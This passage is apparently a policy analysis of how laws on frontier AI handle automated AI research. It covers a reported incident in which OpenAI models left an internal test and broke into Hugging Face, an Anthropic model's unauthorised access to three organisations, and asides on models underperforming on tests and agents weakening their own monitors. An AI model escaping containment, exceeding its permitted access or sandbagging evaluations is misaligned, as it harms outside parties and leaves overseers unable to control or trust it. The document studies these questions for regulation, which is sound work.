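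On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They had left the closed environment of an internal test without instructions to do so. The breach harmed an outside company while the developer was still testing, so it shows how these rules work when something goes wrong before release.

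No American rule clearly required OpenAI to report the incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and Arnold and Llerena found that the laws of California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

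Arnold and Llerena think the breach may meet some of these conditions but doubt it meets all. The models took answers they were not supposed to have, but the public record did not show whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. The last condition is the hardest to meet because the damage was small, far short of fifty deaths or $1 billion.

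The state agency that receives the reports came to a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A court could still interpret the law differently.

The RAISE Act was not yet in effect when the breach occurred. A similar breach in 2027 would be judged by the same definition, and if it met that definition, the developer would have 72 hours to report it to the New York office. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that a developer may instead follow an equivalent federal reporting rule that New York has approved. Executive Order 14409 could not serve as one, because it does not require developers to report incidents. The accord came two months after the breach and would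 have sent the matter to OpenAI's board.

Even a mandatory report might have revealed little. New York's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. Officials would not learn from it how secure the test environment was or whether the company had missed earlier signs. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident back to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A law that requires reports only after harm occurs would not have required one then, when it could have been most useful.

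Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control or stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. They would also require regular reports on unreleased models and let officials investigate and adjust the categories over time. More reports mean more work for companies and agencies, so they suggest longer deadlines for non-urgent incidents and permission to combine reports.

OpenAI has also asked California to require monitoring of "frontier models under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it would leave out an agent that corrupted its successor's training data, because no third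 party would be involved.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal testing?

In the EU, whether the law covers AI development depends mainly on an exemption. The Code gives signatories five days to make a first report to the AI Office when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market or into service. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore argue the Act does not cover internal testing. On this reading, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what an unreleased model did in a test.

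But according to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The wording of Article 55 supports this reading, since it includes risks that stem from a model's development. The argument is strongest against a company that already sells a covered model in the EU and so already has duties under Article 55. For an unreleased model, the exemption, read literally, removes the testing from the whole Act, including Article 55.

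The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which in the Act means planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The models broke into a real company, but OpenAI had meant its test to stay closed. The Commission may have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, and if that put the model on the EU market before the test, the exemption would no longer cover it.

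The Commission has not said publicly which argument it will use. It is also looking at an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first such requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin writes that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

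Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc adds that officials had asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU, which matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level". OpenAI may have a further defence because its breach came before the AI Office could enforce the Act.

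The result will affect far more than security tests, because building a successor is research and development on an AI model. An unreleased model that writes training code for another unreleased model fits the exemption almost perfectly. The Commission has a stronger claim if the model writing the code is already on the EU market, since its developer must assess the risks of its use. To cover the period before a model reaches the market, lawmakers would probably have to narrow the exemption, because it would otherwise apply to any new duty they added to the Act.

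## Finding the ways around capability and compute limits

Even a law that clearly covered AI development would miss much of it if its duties applied only above a certain amount of training compute or a certain test score. A developer can stay under either threshold and still build a model as powerful as the ones lawmakers had in mind. Some developers may do this deliberately, but others will do it without trying, because training methods that need less compute and better tools are useful anyway, and AI systems increasingly help develop both.

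### Doing more with the same compute

A compute threshold works only if the amount of compute needed for a given capability stays about the same. Better training methods and cleaner data reduce that amount every year. If research agents find these gains in algorithmic efficiency faster than people would, a developer can soon stay under the threshold while building a model that would have needed far more compute when lawmakers set it.

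Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) to train today, and lawmakers set their threshold at that figure. The table shows how much compute the same capability would need in later years if efficiency triples every year, and if it instead grows tenfold every year with help from AI.

| Time | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
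| After one year | about 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| After two years | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |

If the threshold stays at 10²⁶, after two years a developer can train the dangerous model with a ninth of that compute in the slower case and a hundredth in the faster one. A cluster that needs 90 days to train the model today would need ten days in the slower case and less than one day in the faster one.

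If the threshold is revised every two years, then just before each revision it will be nine times too high if efficiency triples yearly, or a hundred times too high if efficiency rises tenfold yearly. Officials could instead start with the figure they expect to need in two years. If they expect efficiency to triple yearly, that figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which would cover many models that don't yet have the capability. If efficiency rises tenfold yearly instead, developers could reach the capability with less compute than even this lower threshold within a year. Revisions every six months would limit the error to a factor of about 1.7 in the slower case and 3.2 in the faster one.

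Algorithmic efficiency may already be growing tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives that as a best guess, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds a median of about 10, but the comparisons range from 2 to 400. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level. This measure is close to what a lawmaker needs to know, since the threshold is supposed to keep a known capability from becoming achievable with little compute.

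These figures don't separate out the part that AI systems contributed, and they can't safely be applied to training runs of a different scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's gains to a few changes that produce larger gains in larger training runs, chiefly the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The total gain over the decade might be only 20 times for a small training run, compared with thousands of times for a large one. A small developer may therefore benefit much less than the headline rates suggest.

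To keep a compute threshold up to date, a law can let an agency revise it without new legislation and specify what evidence the agency should use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broad set of capability tests for this purpose. Whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model, an expert panel would adjust the threshold, leaving a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

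The panel would need data from inside the companies, which often keep their best methods secret. Such data would also help settle whether AI progress could accelerate without more chips or researchers. Tadepalli (2026) simulated this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and found that the rate of efficiency growth accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all other inputs together.

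### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation transfers much of a large model's skill to another model using far less training compute. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled language model kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for about 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) more cautiously estimates that the compute saving across a broad range of skills is probably several-fold.

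Distillation has limits. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 80 percent for R1, and a version with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distillation also needs a stronger teacher model, so it mostly helps companies that are catching up. But a leading developer can benefit too, if it keeps a powerful model in-house and sells smaller ones distilled from it.

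Whether a model exceeds a compute limit can depend on which compute the law counts. Under the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation.

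If a student model's compute total counts the operations used to generate its training data but not those used to train its teacher, it would leave out almost all of the teacher's compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that about 4 billion tokens of its output are enough to distil it. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating the whole data set takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train R1.

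Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on a project, including the training of a teacher model. They would exempt models and data that others have released openly, because the developer can seldom find out what those cost to make. A company could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model or data set and then building on it, so Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began. The EU's guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data with no such condition.

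If a rule adds all of a teacher model's training compute to its student's total, a small model for summarising emails could fall under rules for the most dangerous systems because a giant model taught it. A drafter could instead require tests for students of large teachers, and apply the heavier duties only to students that do well on them. The rule must also cover data bought or collected from other companies, which is a problem for compute quotas too.

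Other contributions from AI systems are harder to count. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, for example, that current models help people prepare training tasks. A well-designed task may take few operations to write and still teach a model a lot.

The EU's guidelines also exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. But agents now run experiments, and if they also build the results into the next training run themselves, no human has learnt the lesson, and the compute arguably counts. A developer might regain the exclusion by having an employee read the agents' report. A new rule should state whether the compute that research agents use counts towards the total for the model they are improving.

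### Gains after training

Tools, agent software and extra compute at run time can make a system much more capable after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this weakens "model-level governance", their term for safeguards that depend on the model's own capabilities. They name three sources of improvement outside the model. "Inference gain" comes from more compute at run time, which lets a model reason for longer or try many answers. "Systems gain" comes from tools, prompts and the software that coordinates agents. "Asset gain" comes from things the original testers lacked, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

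These gains can be large and require little extra training compute. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with only 4 billion parameters that matched much larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, through a new way of using run-time compute. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a debugger and a code browser, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. A specialised data set can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

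AI-assisted development can also improve a system without adding to any model's training compute. The agent that Srikanth and colleagues tested improved only through changes to its own code. Outsiders who test a model's research ability could also understate what a company can do with it, because they usually lack the company's private code, records of past experiments and chips.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so regulating those models would still cover the most capable systems. Goemans and colleagues accept that such rules remain useful but reply that cheaper gains put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people. The objection is weaker at a leading AI company because the company combines the best models, the best agent software and the most run-time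 compute.

A better-drafted rule would require developers to test the whole system. Goemans and colleagues suggest estimating what someone could get out of a model with given resources and time, since nobody can find its absolute limit. For automated AI research, the natural system to test is the developer's own agents, with the tools and compute they use every day. The developer would test again after any major change to the tools or compute budget, even if the model stayed the same.

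Goemans and colleagues also consider rules for whole companies and for cloud providers. Rules for a company could cover improvements wherever they came from, though they may favour large incumbents or turn into box-ticking. Cloud providers could look for unusual bursts of run-time compute, but they would have to comply with privacy law and might not be able to tell dangerous work from ordinary heavy use. A fixed limit on run-time compute would also become outdated, as training thresholds do. Tadepalli's central estimate, based mainly on the compute needed at run time, is that efficiency on a fixed task grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

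### Dividing the work

A threshold that applies to each model separately gives developers a reason to divide the work. A company could train several specialised models under the threshold and run them together as one research team. It could train twenty candidates, keep the best and report only the compute for that one. Two firms could also take turns training the same model.

Under the EU's guidelines, a developer that merges existing models, or starts from another model's weights, must include the compute that went into them in its own total. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If two firms in turn each added 30 percent, the model would receive well over a third more training, but on a plain reading neither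 firm would become its provider.

Casper and colleagues would treat firms in a formal partnership as a single developer and count the branches and candidates that a project discards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving discarded branches out. Casper and colleagues would also add a separate threshold for cost, because a company can spend more money to use less compute, or the reverse. For example, it can pay people a lot to write data, which uses almost no compute, instead of generating the data cheaply with a model, which uses a lot.

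A definition based on formal partnership would miss firms that cooperate without a contract. Takeover law has long treated investors who act in concert as one buyer, and a compute rule could use the same test. That test would still miss companies that only learn from each other's published work. Officials would have to measure progress across the industry to notice a feedback loop between labs, like the one in Burtsev's example.

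Developers can also divide a single training run among several clusters of chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a regime that bans training above a set amount of compute and monitors every large cluster. If methods for training across distant sites improve, someone could link many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitoring smaller ones. Internet providers could also look for the data traffic that such training produces, though a skilled operator might disguise it. Each of these measures would bring more ordinary computing under supervision.

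### Models that stay in-house

A developer can avoid a rule that applies at release by keeping a model in-house and using it to help build the smaller models the developer sells. Developers already routinely use models internally before launch, so one could do this without intending to evade the rule.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, using a model internally counts as placing it on the EU market if the model serves internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A model that keeps a company's public chatbot running might meet that description. One that only designs experiments for a future model probably would not, unless regulators treated the future model as the product. The FAQ is not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

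A drafter can avoid the question by attaching duties to the first use of a model in research or development and stating expressly that internal use counts. A limit on which models may exist has to apply even earlier, before training starts. Barnett points out that a company could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copy remained, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte.

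### Jumps between tests

A test shows only what a system can do on the day of the test. In the METR data that Tadepalli uses, the length of tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is about a 2.6-fold increase every six months. If a rule applied to systems that can complete 40-hour tasks, a developer whose best model could complete 16-hour tasks in January could, at that rate, have one that completes 42-hour tasks by July and still have passed every scheduled test.

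One fix is to set the trigger lower. With tests every six months, the duties would have to begin at about 15 hours for the system to stay under 40 until the next test, while with tests every three months they could begin at about 25. These margins assume that capability grows steadily, but it often jumps with a new model. A rule should therefore also require tests when something changes, such as before staff first use a new model and at set points during a long training run.

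Frequent testing is expensive, especially when skilled people must do the same tasks for comparison. Developers could run cheap automatic tests continuously and run the full set only when those scores rise by an agreed amount. Models may also underperform when tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds have a reasonable reply to much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold gets further scrutiny, such as capability tests and a risk assessment, and the results help to decide which safeguards it needs. The paper also says regulators should update the threshold as technology changes and use other measures alongside it. A first filter can be imprecise as long as it picks out most of the models worth a closer look.

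The reply holds if crossing the threshold leads to an inquiry and officials have another way to regulate a dangerous model below it. The EU's AI Act meets both conditions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in that group.

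The reply is much weaker when the threshold is the limit itself, as in a ban on training above a certain size. A model below it is then lawful, and nobody has to examine it. The reply also fails if revisions come too slowly, and the EU's record is discouraging. The law obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, which it can do without a new act of parliament. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the figure already looked outdated and that the Commission planned to brief governments on a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among that year's priorities. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*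 (Bertuzzi, 2026). The figure was the same in early December.

Part of the difficulty is that there are good arguments both for raising the threshold and for lowering it. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and in April observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower it, because a smaller training run can now produce a model that once required a larger one.

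Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise as those models use more compute. If it is meant to cover any model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, it has to fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve. A single number cannot do both, so a law with both aims needs either two thresholds or a separate test for the dangerous capability.

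### Setting the limit by breakout time

Some supporters of a pause in AI development would set the limit by time. They would ask how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from the most capable permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, and keep that time above a chosen minimum. The idea comes from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from having a bomb, an interval arms-control experts call the breakout time.

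A model that is close to a dangerous capability can help its owner develop a model that has it, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. Even if a permitted model is harmless in itself, its owner could therefore use it to build a dangerous one too quickly for others to detect the violation and respond.

A proposal from September 2026 sets the minimum breakout time at two to three years. The true time is hard to estimate, so this minimum is meant to leave at least one year if the estimate is too long. The dangers it covers are fully autonomous self-improvement and help with biological attacks. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by limiting how many chips any one organisation may hold. They could also allow a stronger model if they tightened the limit on chips. If someone leaked a much more efficient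 training method, they would lower the permitted capability level to restore the margin.

This approach accounts for several routes around a fixed limit, because better algorithms, distillation and agent tools all shorten the breakout time. But it depends on a forecast that nobody can yet make well. If chips are fixed and the permitted models would become dangerous after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year implies a breakout time of two years. Across its 80 percent interval, the breakout time ranges from about 14 months to more than six and a half years, without accounting for research agents improving during that time.

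The limit might also have to be set below the level of existing models. The September proposal predicts fully autonomous self-improvement within one or two years and would therefore have companies destroy the weights of some current models, including GPT-6. Barnett's point about deletion applies here, since rivals could not be sure that every copy was gone. Regulators also cannot recall models that were free for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026. A violator could start from one of them even if companies deleted their own models.

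Breakout time is easier to use for deciding when lighter duties, such as reporting, should begin. If an agency needs a year to investigate a company and act on its findings, a reporting duty that begins when the company is three months from a dangerous capability begins nine months too late. Even a rough estimate of breakout time can be enough to catch an error that large.

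## Defining the activity to be regulated

A process rule needs a definition that separates ordinary programming tools from AI systems doing research that nobody supervises. Several bills from 2026 attempt one, and small differences in wording change what they cover. A drafter can test any definition on six cases:

- An engineer accepts suggestions from a code-completion tool while writing a training program.
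- A program tries thousands of combinations of training settings, such as how far each step adjusts the model, and keeps the best.
- An AI system designs the layout of a chip for training AI.
- An agent runs experiments overnight and chooses each one from the results of the last.
- A model writes training data for its successor.
- People at a lab approve every change that agents propose, but do not read the changes.

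The definition should cover different activities depending on the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. If they mainly fear lost oversight and inherited flaws, they should cover the overnight agent, the training data and the unread approvals. They can leave out code completion and tuning, because an engineer sees the code as it appears and a person sets the range that the tuning program searches. A rule about oversight can also leave out the chip layout, because engineers can check it thoroughly before anyone makes the chip. But a rule meant to slow AI progress might include it, since better chips speed up the rest of AI development.

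### Six definitions

An early attempt came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in 2024, the participants agreed that AI systems must not be capable of self-copying or self-improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance". This restriction included creating new AI systems with similar or greater abilities. They stated it as a principle and did not define approval or assistance.

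Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would gather information. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a report when a model shows, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. The requirement would apply only if the developer also knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would apply to developers that agree to federal testing before release. Officials could ask them how far they used AI "to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the model under test. The testers would also check whether the model can do such work "autonomously".

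Three other bills would forbid certain systems or activities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes the bill's definition of that term: any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six such characteristics. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

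The only available descriptions of Rep. Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act are press accounts of a summary. Stan (2026) writes in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that the bill would outlaw models that "recursively self-improve", along with models that alter their own shutdown controls, containment or core objectives.

The most detailed definition is in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft that the Labour MP Alex Sobel later introduced in the UK Parliament, possibly with changes. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The draft defines automated AI research and development as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out such work "to a substantial extent". A system has material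 autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and no person specified or approved these before each material stage.

The table applies each definition to the six cases. The first row gives the results that a rule about oversight and inherited flaws should produce.

| Definition | Code completion | Tuning | Chip layout | Overnight agent | Data for successor | Unread approvals |
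|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired result | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International Dialogues | No | No | No | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | No | No | Not if a person assigned the work | Not if a person assigned the work | Not if a person assigned the work |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Yes | Possibly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps as reviewed work |
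| Sanders–Casar bill | If the model behind the tool is capable enough | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Khanna bill, from press accounts | Only on a broad reading | Unlikely | Only on a broad reading | Only on a broad reading | Only on a broad reading | Only on a broad reading |
| ControlAI's draft | No | No | If nobody approved the design first | If nobody approved each stage first | If nobody approved the method first | No |

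### The activity or the ability

A definition may describe what an AI system can do or what a developer uses it for. Officials can test a model's abilities before a company deploys it, and the company can't hide them by keeping poor records. But a model has the same abilities whoever uses it. The Sanders–Casar bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor characteristic. A hospital could therefore break the law by using a model to summarise patient notes if the model is also good at AI research.

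Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill's definition may cover today's leading models. Reason points out that the sponsors wrote in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

The word "greatly" doesn't narrow the definition much. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason considers it debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill's wording also leaves unclear how much of the process a system must automate, and tuning programs have automated one step of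 it for years.

The bill's definition of superintelligence covers more than a system's present abilities. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes a system that "can easily be modified" to match people across a broad range of tasks. A developer would therefore have to predict what other people could do with the model.

A definition based on the activity would not cover a hospital that uses a model, but would cover a company that uses the same model to develop its successor. It would also miss a model that could take over the research next week but is not yet being used for it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act addresses both use and ability, which suits a bill that only gathers information. For heavier duties, the activity is the safer basis because the duty then depends on something the developer chose to do.

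Recursive self-improvement makes a poor legal definition, even though many legislators fear it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, for example, defines it as requiring a feedback loop. Suppose an agent improves a training program in March and the company uses the program to train a new model in June. Nobody can call this a loop until the June model makes an improvement of its own, and until then each step looks like ordinary development.

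The press accounts of Khanna's bill don't define "recursively self-improve." The ban would cover nothing under Anthropic's narrow definition, but could cover even code completion under a broad one. Casar also wants a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement alone. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Reason found that the act uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

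The rest of Khanna's clause is easier to apply because it names particular events, such as a model changing its own shutdown controls, that can be checked in logs. The Sanders–Casar bill has a much wider version, which Roll Call paraphrases as a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, the largest group (393) concerns systems that improve while in use, some by editing their own instructions, memory or stored skills. An AI office assistant that saves a note about its user's preferred report layout has arguably modified its own functions.

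### How independently the system works

Definitions of "automated" AI research differ in how independent the system must be. Fist and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and reserve "fully automated" for a process that AI systems run from end to end. ControlAI uses nearly the same phrase only for systems with material autonomy. A law that left the term undefined could be read broadly enough to cover a code-completion tool, or so narrowly that it covered almost nothing.

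The AI Incident Reporting Act's clause on AI research covers almost nothing because it includes the word "unprompted". Research agents work from instructions. If an engineer tells an agent to make a model train faster, the engineer has prompted it, even if it then works alone for a week. The clause would mainly cover an agent that took up AI research when its task was something else. The bill's clauses on cyberattacks and weapons have no such condition, and a dangerous capability is enough for them to apply. Without that word, the AI research clause could cover the overnight agent and the model that writes training data. A developer could still avoid a report by concluding that the work had no serious implications for security or safety.

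The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act does not define "autonomously", but it also lets officials ask for an estimate of AI work done "without human review", which is easier to count. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the sponsors want to learn how fast companies are handing AI development over to machines. The estimate could mislead them about a lab where engineers approve changes without reading them, because the lab's records would show that people had reviewed everything. An engineer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has, on average, 72 seconds to review each one.

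The International Dialogues statement has a similar weakness, because explicit approval need not be informed. The added requirement of "assistance" would help if it meant a real contribution to the work, but not if supplying the chips were enough.

ControlAI's test fits the overnight agent well. If a researcher approves a plan for ten experiments, the agent that runs them lacks material autonomy. If the agent adds an eleventh experiment of its own, it may have material autonomy, depending on what counts as a "material stage", which the draft does not define. Approval counts under the test even if the researcher never read the plan, but another section of the draft has wording that would fix this. For skills such as hacking, that section treats a system as independent when human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or too slight to amount to meaningful direction. The draft does not apply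 this wording to AI research, but a legislature could do so with a short cross-reference.

The definition should also say when a person must review the work. Someone who reads an agent's report in the morning can still discard a faulty result, but can't undo the agent's break-in to another company's systems overnight. Training data doesn't need immediate review, as long as someone checks it before training begins.

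### Which work counts

The term "AI research and development" clearly includes designing a model and writing its training code. It is less clear which other work the term includes, so listing the regulated activities is safer. ControlAI's list includes research ideas, training and testing, data, reward signals, the management of whole research projects, and chips.

Any list of regulated activities should cover work on data and reward signals, because both can carry flaws into the next model. It should also name grading, which a company might otherwise treat as quality control and therefore outside the rules. A drafter should add work on the code that monitors and contains research agents, which ControlAI's list does not mention. An agent that weakens its own monitor makes every later check less reliable, even though it has not improved any model.

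Chips are the most debatable item. ControlAI's list includes making, packaging and testing hardware meant mainly for AI, so it might cover an automated inspection station in a chip factory. A new chip design takes many months to reach a data centre, and much of the work happens at companies that don't train frontier models. Legislators who want to limit the speed of AI progress could write a separate rule for chips, with duties that suit the chip industry.

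### Which developers

ControlAI's draft applies to any "person", so a student who let an agent choose its own experiments on a small model could meet its definition. The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act covers developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as posing significant risks, including a firm whose fine-tuning brings a model over the threshold. But it would not cover a start-up that did its research with a rented model, because the start-up neither trained nor modified that model. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would apply only to developers that sign a testing agreement with the government, so a company could avoid it by not signing.

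A drafter can solve several of these problems by defining the activity according to the model being built. If the rule covers work that goes into a frontier model, it applies to the company building that model, regardless of who supplied the agents. It doesn't cover university experiments on small models, so they need no special exemption.

Under this definition, publishing an open-source tool that generates training data would not be regulated, but running it to train a frontier model would be. A general exemption for open-source tools would be easy to abuse, since a large company could publish its research agent and keep using it unregulated.

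If the rule covered only the final training run, AI agents could do nearly all the research beforehand, on small models, with nobody supervising them. The definition therefore has to include small experiments whose results the developer means to use in a frontier model.

### Safety research

Many lawmakers will want to exempt safety research, or even encourage it. Fist and colleagues suggest that if automated research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources out of the riskiest activities. Those resources could go to research that makes further automation safer. Someone must then decide which projects count as safety research, and many projects advance both safety and capabilities.

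Much safety research aims to check the work of AI systems more reliably, but automatic improvement also depends on reliable checking. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can stand in for human judgement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and find that systems improve themselves more successfully with signals nearer the top. A better automatic checker could therefore help people catch a model's mistakes and also help the model train its successor. Similarly, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer training, as a way to teach AI systems what people want. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular products.

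ControlAI's draft has no safety exemption. Good intentions are no defence, and neither is a claim that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". This closes a loophole, because any company can describe its research as safety research, but it could also outlaw some of the most useful work. In Anthropic's study of how weak models can supervise stronger ones, the agents designed every experiment themselves. The study would probably meet the draft's definition unless a person approved each stage in advance.

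A rule could instead be based on how the results are used, so that regulators would not have to inquire into motives. Agents could work freely on any subject as long as they ran in isolation and nothing they produced went into a frontier model. If a company later wanted to use one of their methods, people would have to review it first. The review would delay some safety improvements just when they became useful. The rule also could not stop a researcher from reading the agents' report and rebuilding the method by hand, but that researcher would then at least understand how it worked.

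### A model clause

A clause for a rule about oversight and inherited flaws might read as follows.

> "Automated AI research" means work for a frontier model in which an AI system does any of the following without meaningful human review: (a) chooses or designs experiments; (b) writes or changes code used to train, test, monitor or contain AI systems; or (c) writes or selects training data, sets training tasks, or grades answers used in training or testing. Work is for a frontier model if its results go into such a model, or if the developer intends that they will. Review is meaningful only if a person with the expertise, time and authority to reject the work examines all of it or a sample large enough to reveal serious faults. The review must come before an experiment starts, before code runs outside an isolated test, and before data or a grading system is used. A search for numerical settings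 within limits that a person has chosen is not automated AI research.

Code completion falls outside this clause if the engineer reads the suggestions, and paragraph (4) excludes ordinary tuning. Chip layouts are not on the list. The overnight agent is covered when it works towards a frontier model, because it picks each experiment after seeing the results of the last and no person could have reviewed the choice. Training data is covered unless someone checks it properly, and approving it without reading it does not count.

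The sampling test in paragraph (3) is likely to miss rare faults. If one document in a million is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including one. A reviewer would need to read about three million documents for a 95 percent chance. Checking how the model produced the data would help, but a deceptive agent could make the method look harmless too.

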